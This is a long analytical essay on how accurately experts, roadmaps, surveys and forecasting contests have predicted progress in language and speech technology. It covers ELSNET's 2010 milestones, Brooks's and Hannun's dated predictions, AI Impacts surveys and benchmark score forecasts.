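Forecasters have foreseen one technology replacing another when the change was already under way. In September 2023 Metaculus opened a question, *Will large language models become the state of the art* (2023), on whether large language models would overtake other systems in machine translation that year. The forecast reached 98%, and the question resolved as yes in December. Three months' notice is enough for a company to change its plans for the next product, but it doesn't help with a ten-year forecast.

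Suppose forecasters always got two years' warning of a jump. In the model with two large jumps a decade, this would eliminate the error from jumps in a two-year forecast. In a ten-year forecast, jumps in the last eight years would still be unpredictable, and the standard deviation would fall only from 5.7 years to 5.1. Premise 3 can therefore be false in the short term, when specialists see the next method being tested, and still be true for most of a decade.

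### Accuracy at different horizons

Old forecasts are poor evidence of whether people can forecast ten years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for systematic studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and most studies didn't compare the forecasts with a simple method, so a high success rate could just mean that the forecasts were easy.

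*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods did best on dates, while expert judgement produced the most forecasts that eventually came true. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. The study grew out of work for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

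This supports a narrow version of premise 3, in which experts can often predict what will happen but not when. Quantitative methods gave more accurate dates, but the methods may not be the reason. People use them where good data exist, and technologies with good data may be easier to forecast. Muehlhauser says that, in general, few studies can separate such causes, and he was also unconvinced by how Fye and colleagues modelled random guessing.

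Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Muehlhauser's review, commissioned a follow-up study of longer-range forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen. That makes little sense for forecasts such as the 1983 one that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not become numerous by 2000. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

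Computing may be easier to forecast than most subjects. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. However, Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation 33 years to appear. Their 80% success rate shows that they picked the right innovations, but not whether they could have predicted the date of one to within five years.

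Forecasts with stated probabilities allow a better test, but most cover short periods. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, most questions closed within six months. Open Philanthropy published data on how often forecasters gave more than 50% to the outcome that occurred. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. The "superforecasters", whom the project had selected for accuracy, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods too, but ten years is almost ten times as far ahead as the longest horizon in those data.

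Forecasting AI even one year ahead can be hard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. The best score at the start was 72%, and many forecasters expected it to approach 90% by the end of the year. It reached about 80%, so they had predicted more than twice the actual gain. They had plausible reasons, including that benchmark scores usually rise fast in the middle of an S-curve.

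The best evidence at ten years and beyond comes from world politics. Muehlhauser quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 whose deadlines had passed by 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions.

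The measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The averages over all three horizons were:

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
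| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups did better than a forecast based on the average frequency, which they could not have known in advance. Specialist knowledge helped on the nuclear weapons questions but not on the border questions. The score worsened by 0.002 for each additional year ahead on the nuclear questions and by 0.005 on the border questions, so how fast accuracy declines depends heavily on the subject.

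Part of this decline arises because more of the events had happened by the later horizons. Of the events in the 42 nuclear questions, one happened within five years, four within ten and five within 25. Rare events are easy to score well on, because "almost certainly not" is usually right. Someone who knew only these frequencies would have scored 0.02 at five years, 0.09 at ten and 0.10 at 25, a rise about twice as large as the one Tetlock and colleagues measured. Compared with this benchmark, the specialists did best at the two longer horizons. The worsening scores are therefore poor evidence that forecasting skill declines at longer horizons.

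The result is encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but it is weak evidence that language technology can be forecast. All the nuclear events came from three countries, and 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions involved a change in 25 years, whereas the leading type of language system changed twice within about a decade.

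Their participants also made an error that bears on premise 4. Most of those who gave an event a 10% chance or more in the first five years raised that figure too little for the longer periods, perhaps because people stay too close to their first answer. If an event has a constant chance f each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. In the model with two large jumps a decade, a forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a jump within two years at 33% should put it at 86% for ten. Someone who raises it only to 50% will plan as if a decade without a jump had an even chance, when its chance is about one in seven.

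## Ten-year roadmaps and dated predictions

In November 2000, ELSNET, a European network of language and speech technology research groups, held a meeting in Katwijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, where researchers tried to work out what the technology would be able to do by 2010. It co-organised a second meeting, with more than 40 researchers, in July 2001. The milestones from these meetings can now be checked against what happened. Because the participants worked on the technology themselves, the results are a good test of how far ahead specialists can plan.

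### How a roadmap works

Busemann and Uszkoreit built a website where ELSNET could publish its roadmaps. Each milestone has a short name, a definition and an index that places it on a ten-year timeline. A milestone may be a technology, a resource such as a dictionary, a tool for developers, or an application. The website displays the milestones on a three-lane road that runs uphill into the distance. Clicking a milestone brings up the others it "enables" or "supports", and a user can follow these links for several steps.

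Busemann and Uszkoreit wanted precise milestones. They thought a milestone for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, should specify the output, the kinds of grammar it accepts and the time it needs for a gigabyte of text. They rejected "machine translation" as a milestone because people would never agree on whether anyone had achieved it. They suggested counting a milestone as reached when a tested prototype exists that a company could take over. But the website also accepted vague entries.

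A graph of this kind can represent one cause of jumps. Suppose a large dictionary of word meanings would let programs choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word, which would make better translation, search and question answering possible. If the dictionary is the last missing part, all three applications should improve soon after somebody finishes it. Nobody could predict this from a trend line for translation. The graph also shows that if the dictionary is three years late, the applications will probably be late too.

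However, each milestone has a single date and no probability. If an application needs three technologies, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2006, the chance that all three will be ready by then is only 12.5%. If the application needs just one of the three, the chance is 87.5%. The links do not show which case applies. They also do not show how much improvement a milestone would bring, so readers cannot use the graph to tell a jump from an ordinary year's progress.

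The most serious limitation of a roadmap is that it contains only milestones somebody has thought of, so it leaves out any method not yet proposed, even one that would make half the graph unnecessary. Frequent revision would help, but Busemann and Uszkoreit found it difficult to get experts to refine the roadmaps in their spare time after the workshops. They also considered roadmaps feasible for only five or six years, although their own timeline covered ten.

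### The ELSNET milestones for 2010

Bernsen gave a year for each milestone in speech technology. Each date is when the technology would be ready to deploy in at least one major language, even if it was expensive and had few customers. A product launch therefore shows that a milestone had been reached by then, possibly earlier. Eisele and Ziegler-Eisele sorted milestones for written language into short, medium and long term, and hoped for all of them within about ten years.

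The dates in the third column are approximate, and another judge could move some of them by several years.

| Milestone | Expected | Reached | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering simple factual questions | Short term | 2002 | Text search with rules and hand-built dictionaries |
| Merging several documents in a summary | Medium term | 2001 for news, 2023 for most subjects | Selecting and combining sentences, later language models |
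| Deducing answers from several sources | Medium term | 2011 for quiz questions, 2023 for most subjects | Search with many scoring programs, later language models |
| Multi-purpose spoken assistants | 2006 | 2011 | Statistical speech recognition and a fixed set of tasks |
| Useful transcripts of meetings | 2006 | 2018 | Neural networks |
| Useful summaries of meetings | 2008 | 2023 | Language models |
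| Translator's workbench with stored translations and machine translation | Long term | 2010 | Combining existing programs |
| Well-structured text in a suitable style | Long term | 2022 | Language models |
| Explaining the reasoning behind an answer | Long term | 2022, in a loose sense | Language models |

The short-term forecasts did well, partly because they described technology that was almost ready. In a US government evaluation in 2002, the best program answered more than 80% of 500 factual questions correctly. Eisele and Ziegler-Eisele noted that another short-term milestone, machine translation good enough to convey the gist of a foreign text, was already available free on the web.

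Two of the medium-term milestones have two dates each because their wording allows an easy and a hard version. Columbia University's Newsblaster was merging reports of the same event from different news sites in 2001, before the roadmap came out. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, weighed evidence from many texts, but mainly to choose between short candidate answers. Neither system could have written a reliable comparison of the treatments recommended for a particular patient, which was one of the roadmap's intended uses for summaries.

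Most of the harder milestones were more than ten years late, and five of them arrived within about two years of each other. The roadmap had spread them out over time because some looked more difficult than others, but they all depended on the same method. As with other milestones that share a cause, a forecaster who is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the rest in the same direction. The translator's workbench arrived on time because developers only had to combine existing programs.

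Bernsen knew that some of his milestones were vague. His list has speech-driven personal assistants in 2006, but he wrote that nobody could put a date on them because everything depends on what the assistant has to do. He gave no date for conversation and spoken translation with unlimited vocabulary, which he called "dreams" and placed after 2010. Chatbots could hold open-ended spoken conversations from 2023.

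### Steps that turned out to be unnecessary

Eisele and Ziegler-Eisele also listed 24 basic technologies that the applications would depend on. Eleven of them, including seven of the nine short-term ones, are about ontologies or about annotation and markup, in which people label texts by hand. An ontology is a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them, which might record that a taxi is a kind of car. The first three recommendations to European funders were for large dictionaries, better ontologies and annotated collections of text.

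Researchers reached some of these milestones on time. For example, the World Wide Web Consortium published a standard language for ontologies in 2004. But the language models that later met the harder milestones learned mostly from ordinary text. In these cases the plan was wrong about which steps would lead to the harder milestones, and a forecaster who measured progress by those steps would have thought the field was closer to its goals than it was.

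Under the plan for the Semantic Web, web publishers would add labels that machines could interpret, and software agents would go from page to page carrying out tasks. Eisele and Ziegler-Eisele asked who would do all the labelling, and warned that without easy tools the idea would have little impact for a long time. The agents of 2025 and 2026 do carry out tasks on the web, but they read the same pages as people.

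The roadmap's editors considered it too expensive to annotate text by hand for every language and subject, and wanted methods that could learn as much as possible from raw text. But they thought that training simple statistical models on massive amounts of data would often be infeasible, and expected the best systems to combine statistics with grammars and ontologies. Annotation is still used today, since developers tune language models on examples that people have written or rated.

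Bernsen made a similar mistake about synthetic speech. He expected that by 2005, voices generated from a model of the resonances of human speech would replace voices assembled from recorded fragments. Developers still widely used recorded fragments until neural networks replaced them in the late 2010s.

### Forecasts, goals and requests for money

Later outlooks had the advantage of neural networks, but some repeated ELSNET's error about methods. In late 2018, Zhou, Duan and colleagues set out Microsoft Research Asia's expectations in *The Next 10 Years Look Golden for Natural Language Processing Research*. They predicted that within ten years machines would interpret at meetings, order food and tickets on request, write many news articles, correct a learner's pronunciation, and find flaws in contracts. A climber would be able to describe a view to a phone, add a photo and get a poem back.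 Two years before the deadline, AI systems can do all of these things, although it is harder to say how many people use them for each.

The research plan in the same article was much less accurate than its forecast of capabilities, which proved accurate because it did not depend on the choice of method. The "ideal" system would first label the parts of speech, grammatical relations and names in a sentence, then pass the result to a neural network. Zhou and colleagues also wanted to build a large database of common sense, because people rarely write down facts such as that an elephant is bigger than a butterfly. They spent only one sentence on the possibility that larger models and more text might bring further improvements. GPT-3, which was mainly a larger model trained on more text, came out less than two years later and had a good deal of everyday knowledge.

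Some outlooks give no dates. *The Dawn of the Human-Machine Era* (Sayers, Sousa-Silva and colleagues, 2021), written for LITHME, a European research network on language and technology, predicted that people would "soon" speak both "through" and "to" technology. Speaking "through" it meant using glasses and earphones that translate a conversation in the speaker's own voice and adjust the lip movements to match. Speaking "to" it meant having long conversations with it on almost any subject. ChatGPT made the second kind common within two years, but the glasses can't be judged late or on time because the prediction had no date.

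The outlook opens with a 2016 forecast that does have a date: within ten years, many millions of people would be wearing unobtrusive devices that add high-resolution images to their view of the world. The ten years are over, and the forecast appears to have failed. Companies have sold millions of smart glasses, but most have a camera and speakers and no display.

European Language Equality, an EU-funded project, set a goal rather than making a forecast. It surveyed 321 developers and researchers from 223 organisations between June and October 2021. *Results of the Forward-looking Community-wide Consultation* (Daly, Dunne and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of them wanted "deep natural language understanding" by 2030. They hoped for a "leap" from superficial processing to real understanding, with natural conversation for all Europeans in their own languages. On average, respondents rated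 the likely effectiveness of a research programme of ten years or more in achieving this at 4.2 out of 5.

Unlike a dated forecast, a goal can be missed without anyone having been wrong about the future. Rehm and Way turned the project's goals into a request for €840 million from the EU over nine years, plus €20 to €50 million for each language from the countries taking part. Such a request describes what researchers expect, or hope for, if they get the money. The goals were for 2030, but the programme would have run from 2024 to 2032, and its last three-year phase would have started only in the target year. A forecaster should therefore not read 2030 as the year in which these researchers thought deep understanding most likely.

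The survey's 4.2 should also be treated with caution, because 73% of the participating organisations were universities or other research institutions, which a long research programme would be likely to fund. The ELSNET roadmaps similarly combined forecasting with advocacy. Bernsen expected his timeline to interest funding agencies, and ended with proposals for strengthening European research. Seeking funding gives roadmap writers a reason to choose dates that are close enough to attract it.

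Much of the leap that the developers described had arrived in the larger languages by 2023. It came mainly from American companies that had scaled up language models, whereas many respondents had used terms such as "symbolic AI" and "hybrid intelligence". The condition about every European's own language is stricter, and Rehm and Way reported that more than half of about 90 languages surveyed had weak technological support or none. The goal also has no agreed test for "deep understanding", so people will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether the field has reached it.

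### Hannun on speech technology in 2030

Individuals can publish dated predictions without waiting for a community to agree. Surveys collect many such predictions at once, and some writers, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, have published whole scenarios. In August 2021, Hannun, a speech researcher, made nine predictions about the state of his field in 2030, and he was sure that many of them would prove wrong.

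Several of his technical predictions identified a real need but got the solution wrong. He thought assistants would require more than a bare transcript, because they have to respond to the meaning of a request, so he expected speech recognisers to pass on a weighted graph of possible wordings. Developers have since built models that process the sound directly, without a separate transcript.

Hannun also expected speech recognition to move onto phones and other devices, which requires smaller models. He saw little left to gain from storing each parameter in fewer bits, since going from 8 bits to 1 would shrink a model by at most a factor of eight. He preferred sparsity, in which most parameters are zero and the device can ignore them. Storing parameters in 4 bits has since become routine, while this kind of sparsity remains less common. Halving the memory with a simple technique was more attractive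 than a larger saving that needed new software and perhaps new chips, a difficulty Hannun had mentioned.

Other predictions are hard to score. Hannun expected machines to do 99% of transcription by 2030, with people checking the results and handling difficult recordings. That looks likely, but nobody publishes a count of all the transcripts that people and machines produce.

His most important miss was about voice assistants, which he said would improve "incrementally, not fundamentally". He argued that speech recognition was no longer the bottleneck. Assistants still could not hold a conversation, take earlier remarks into account or answer questions on a wide range of subjects, and he did not expect anyone to solve these problems by 2030. Fifteen months after his prediction, ChatGPT could do all three in writing. It could speak by the autumn of 2023, and in 2025 Amazon launched a version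 of its Alexa assistant built on language models.

The three abilities he named have improved far more than "incrementally" suggests. His forecast is still partly defensible, because the assistants already in people's phones and speakers changed little for about three years after he made it, and anyone who requires perfect language understanding can still call the problem unsolved. He identified the bottleneck correctly but misjudged how soon it would be overcome, even though he was writing more than a year after OpenAI began offering GPT-3. In the same paper, he warned that long-term forecasts tend to be too pessimistic.

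Hannun also predicted that we would not be wearing voice-controlled augmented reality glasses by 2030. Three months earlier, Sayers and colleagues had expected such glasses soon. Meta began selling glasses with a display and a voice assistant in September 2025, so Hannun was wrong if the milestone is that the technology exists, but he may well be right if it is that people widely use it.

### Brooks's yearly scorecard

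On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. The first review (Brooks, 2019) repeated the original wording and explained the dates. Some dates mark the earliest year an event could happen, others mark the latest, and a few predictions have both.

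One of those few was about the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Brooks expected general agreement on what it was between 2023 and 2027, and added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers. In his January 2024 review, he decided that it had arrived in 2023 as large language models, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported the prediction as a success. He was also right that the work had already been published, since the paper that introduced the transformer had come out in June 2017.

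Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that he had no idea the development he had predicted would be language models, and that he was lucky with the date. As late as 2023 he had thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He had tried to estimate how fast research ideas, hype and new products spread, based on 42 years of watching the field. When a reader asked him in 2019 which papers he had in mind, he replied that there were tens of thousands a year and that nobody could know which line of work would succeed.

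We can calculate how impressive the date is. Suppose that big new things arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that the first one after January 2018 comes in the five years from 2023 to 2027 is

e^(−5λ) − e^(−10λ)

This probability peaks at 25%, when the events occur about once every seven years. A guess made with no knowledge of the subject would therefore have failed at least three times out of four. Brooks's single success is weak evidence of skill.

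It also depends on two generous readings. Language models are not obviously "beyond deep learning", since Brooks describes them as built on deep networks with many more layers. The arrival date also depends on whose agreement counts. For many language researchers, the great change came with BERT in 2018 or GPT-3 in 2020, which would make "no earlier than 2023" wrong. Brooks meant wider recognition, but ChatGPT still came out a month before his window opened. He argues that the public knew of it in December 2022 but that it became the big thing only during 2023.

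Brooks may have been too hard on himself about another prediction. In 2018 he expected companies to deploy, in 2025, a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and avoids obvious repetition. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, because language models would need some additional form of memory. But from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is roughly this kind of memory. If that is enough, his seven-year forecast was right to within a year, though it was too early if the agent must also understand "the flow of human worlds", as he now puts it.

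Brooks has a reputation as a pessimist, but he predicted the arrival of conversational agents much more accurately than Hannun did, and three and a half years earlier. Hannun knew more about the state of speech technology in 2021, but he reasoned from the difficulty of the remaining problems. Brooks expected deployment to be quick once someone had a working demonstration, because home speakers were already on sale. Two forecasts are too few to show that Brooks's way of reasoning is better in general.

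His overall record is harder to interpret, because a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct even if nobody ever builds the thing. Only two of the 14 predictions in his table on AI and robotics have both an earliest and a latest date for the same event. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) scored seven more of his predictions early, so none with a date before 2030 is still open. Two of the seven were about robots that he had said would come no earlier than 2028. He counted both as accurate but admitted that he had expected more progress.

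Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that look like the one he predicted but differ in substance. His example is driverless taxis that rely on people who can step in remotely. Brooks is right that such cases are hard to score, but the category lets the forecaster decide after the event what the prediction meant. An outside judge with rules fixed in advance would be more reliable.

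In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the following ten years, one of them about language models. He expects that models able to explain which data led to which outputs will be the key to useful products, and that companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep models under control. He counts the source links in Google Gemini's answers as an early step. His prediction is close to ELSNET's long-term milestone of systems that explain their reasoning. Language models have written out steps of reasoning since 2022, but those steps may not be how the model arrived at its answer. Brooks's version is stricter because it requires tracing an output to the data behind it, but he has not specified how complete the explanation must be.

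## Asking experts and forecasters for dates and scores

Hannun and Brooks each published only their own predictions, so luck could explain much of how those turned out. A survey collects dates from many people. If the organisers repeat it, they can also see whether those dates stay the same, move earlier or keep moving later.

### Speech researchers from 1997 to 2021

Every six years since 1997, people attending a specialist workshop on speech recognition have received a list of statements about the future of their field and put a year on each. They may give a past year if they think a statement has already come true, or answer "never". The first list had twelve statements, and the organisers had added eighteen more by 2015. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, report the results of all five surveys. These totals cover only the original twelve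 statements:

| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the median predicted date slipped by 18 years, so after 12 more years of research the future described in the statements looked six years further away. Good forecasts change when there is news, but they shouldn't keep changing in the same direction. If the respondents of 1997 could have guessed that they would later push their dates back, they should have chosen later dates in 1997.

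The change came between 2009 and 2015, when the median moved three years closer although six years had passed. In their report on the first four surveys, also called *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer suggest that Apple's launch of Siri and the growing success of neural networks had raised confidence. They describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism, which is true of the "never" answers, but the median was only one year nearer to its survey date than in 2015.

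The 1997 respondents found their answers so discouraging that they agreed not to publish them, for fear of the effect on funding agencies. The results appeared only in 2005, together with those of the second survey, in which just 4% of respondents had given their names. These respondents had less reason to choose encouraging dates than roadmap writers, who put their names to a public plan, but their dates still turned out too early for several products.

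The medians for six of the statements show how different the errors were:

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by voice over the phone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Speech recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
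| A person can talk to a machine by phone for over ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most speech recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | not asked | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |

The flight-booking statement is an adoption milestone, so a forecaster could have predicted speech recognition error rates perfectly and still gotten it wrong. It receded because people started booking on websites, and speech recognition had little to do with it. The share of respondents answering "never" rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015, when respondents mentioned that the web was easier to use for this task.

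Microsoft built dictation into Windows Vista, released in 2007, so the statement about dictation on PCs, read literally, came true soon afterwards. The 1997 respondents had therefore predicted it too early. Yet the 2009 respondents still placed it in the future, with a median date of 2015, perhaps because they had in mind dictation that people actually use.

### The undetected machine and the end of a method

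For twelve years the median date for the ten-minute phone conversation was 2050. Respondents may have meant little more than "a long way off". Moore and Marxer found that respondents prefer round numbers, and answers to the first twelve statements peaked at 2050 in each of the first four surveys. About a third of respondents in 1997, 2003 and 2009 thought the conversation would never be possible. That share fell to 5% in 2015 and zero in 2021.

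The change in 2015 is notable because no machine could hold such a conversation at the time. Siri handled short requests, and the first transformer was still two years away. The respondents had seen neural networks improve speech recognition and seem to have concluded that researchers would overcome the other obstacles too. They were right, and 2030 now looks, if anything, too late. Voice systems built on language models can keep up a conversation for ten minutes, and the statement only requires that a caller not notice they are talking to a machine, which is much easier than deceiving a suspicious judge for two hours.

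The sixth statement, about most systems abandoning hidden Markov models, is a method milestone. These models treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Each state has probabilities for the sound it produces and for the state that comes next. The recogniser looks for the sequence of states, and so of words, that best explains the recording. When the survey first included this statement in 2003, such models had dominated the field for about two decades, and 41% of respondents thought most systems would never abandon them. That share later fell to 29%, then 9%, then zero.

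Around 2010, neural networks began to replace the part of these systems that estimated probabilities. Later networks replaced the whole system. Google put a recogniser of this kind on its Pixel phones in 2019, and OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, also has no hidden Markov model. Nobody counts all the world's speech recognisers, but the changeover probably came in the early 2020s. If so, the 2003 median was about 15 to 20 years too late, and the 2015 median was only a few years off.

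These researchers predicted dates that were too early for several products and much too late for the replacement of their own methods. The second error is directly relevant to premise 3, that nobody can foresee when milestones will arrive. In 2003 specialists had almost no idea when their main technique would be replaced. By 2015 they had a fairly good idea, but the replacement was already visibly under way.

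Ray Kurzweil, an outsider, did no better overall than the specialists. Six of the statements added in 2003 came from his books. He had expected telephones that translate between callers in the 2000s, while the 2003 respondents expected them in 2030. Skype began translating calls between a few languages in 2014, and by 2025 Apple and Google were building call translation into ordinary phones. Kurzweil was therefore at least five years too early, and the specialists were at least five years too late. He also expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking. That still hasn't happened, and almost half of the 2003 respondents thought it never would.

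The latest survey had only 21 respondents, so its results need particular care. If all of them answered all twelve statements, the 2% who said "never" amounts to six answers: three about the end of any need for speech research, two about a future in which people go hoarse from talking to computers, and one about flights. If 13% of the workshop's attendees believed that a statement would never come true, a random sample of 21 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The respondents were also not chosen at random. In 2021, 62% gave their names, which Moore and Marxer take as a sign of diligence, but optimists may also have been keener to reply. The fall in "never" answers about the phone conversation is more reliable evidence, since most of it had already happened in the larger 2015 survey.

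### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group about a much wider range of tasks. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 survey respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The most discussed question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents get a similar question about every occupation.

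Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the years by which respondents together saw a 50% chance of each:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in little more than one. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 survey and the next one, but language systems had not made nearly 13 years of progress in that time, and GPT-3 had already been available for two years before the 2022 survey. Much of the shift therefore looks like researchers catching up with earlier progress. Dates for more specific tasks moved far less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average change was one year.

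The two columns are also hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, yet respondents put the milestone for jobs about 70 years after the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupation question comes after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may make respondents think of more obstacles.

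A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and gave years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). The other half were given years and gave probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). In 2023 the first group put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys. But both surveys used both wordings, and the shift was also statistically significant among respondents who received the same wording. The surveys are therefore better evidence that expectations changed than of how far away respondents think high-level machine intelligence is.

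Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The 2047 date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent. If three people put the chance of an event by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%, the average is 55%, so the combined curve is already past 50% even though two of the three think the event is less likely than not by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

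Some critics doubt that the respondents represent the field. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) noted that only 15% of the people contacted had taken part, and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups of researchers they compared had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could check, but they couldn't check the opinions of people who never replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests a bias toward researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and adds that experts have no track record in forecasting AGI by which to judge them.

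### How the 2016 dates turned out

The first AI Impacts survey is now ten years old, so its shorter-range answers directly test how well experts can forecast language technology a decade ahead. Its results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The third column below is approximate because, for most of these tasks, nobody ran the exact test the survey described.

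| Task | Median date in 2016 | AI could do it by about |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python programs from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021 |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 |
| Writing a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2026 | 2023 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

The first three forecasts were late by one to three years, which is a good result for predictions made eight to ten years ahead. The respondents got the capabilities roughly right even though they answered before Google introduced the transformer and could not have known how the machines would achieve them.

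Respondents may have done well on the language tasks because they tended to guess about ten years for most things. They put about three quarters of the survey's 32 tasks between five and thirteen years away, including tasks as different as folding laundry and answering questions with the help of the web. Someone who had answered "about ten years" to everything would have done nearly as well on the language tasks. The same habit would also explain why they were too early about laundry, which they expected a robot to fold as well as a shop worker by about 2022. Their forecast for the Putnam, which fell outside the usual range, was wrong by a quarter of a century.

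For 15 of 18 tasks, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents had in 2016, even though the technology had improved. Predicted dates also receded in the speech surveys, but here part of the shift may come from the survey design. Grace and colleagues kept all the old tasks, whether or not they thought AI could already do them, and asked how many years remained until AI could do each one or how likely it was to be able to by some future year. Unlike the speech researchers, respondents couldn't give a past date, so a milestone reached long ago may get a later date in every new survey.

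These milestones are also hard to settle because the surveys ask when a task will be "feasible", not when somebody will do it. A judge who required a demonstration could move some of the dates in the last column by a year or two. That would matter for translation and essays but would make no difference to the error on the Putnam.

### Contests that ask for a score

Asking for a benchmark score avoids most of these disputes because everyone can look up the score on the closing date. Forecasters who give a range as well as a best guess show how sure they are.

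In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest with prize money for forecasting the best scores on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

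| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but the scores rose by 43. The forecast for 2025 was about 52%, a level that models reached roughly three years early. Steinhardt himself had found the forecasts surprisingly optimistic. Progress was slower than forecasters expected on a third benchmark, which measures whether image recognition withstands deliberate attempts to confuse it.

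The MATH result came almost entirely from one system, Google's Minerva, announced at the end of June 2022. Before that, the best published score was 6.9%. Had the contest closed a week earlier, the forecasts would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. Minerva was a large language model further trained on scientific and mathematical text. It scored 33.6% by writing out its steps. Google raised that to the final score by having it attempt each problem many times and taking the most common answer.

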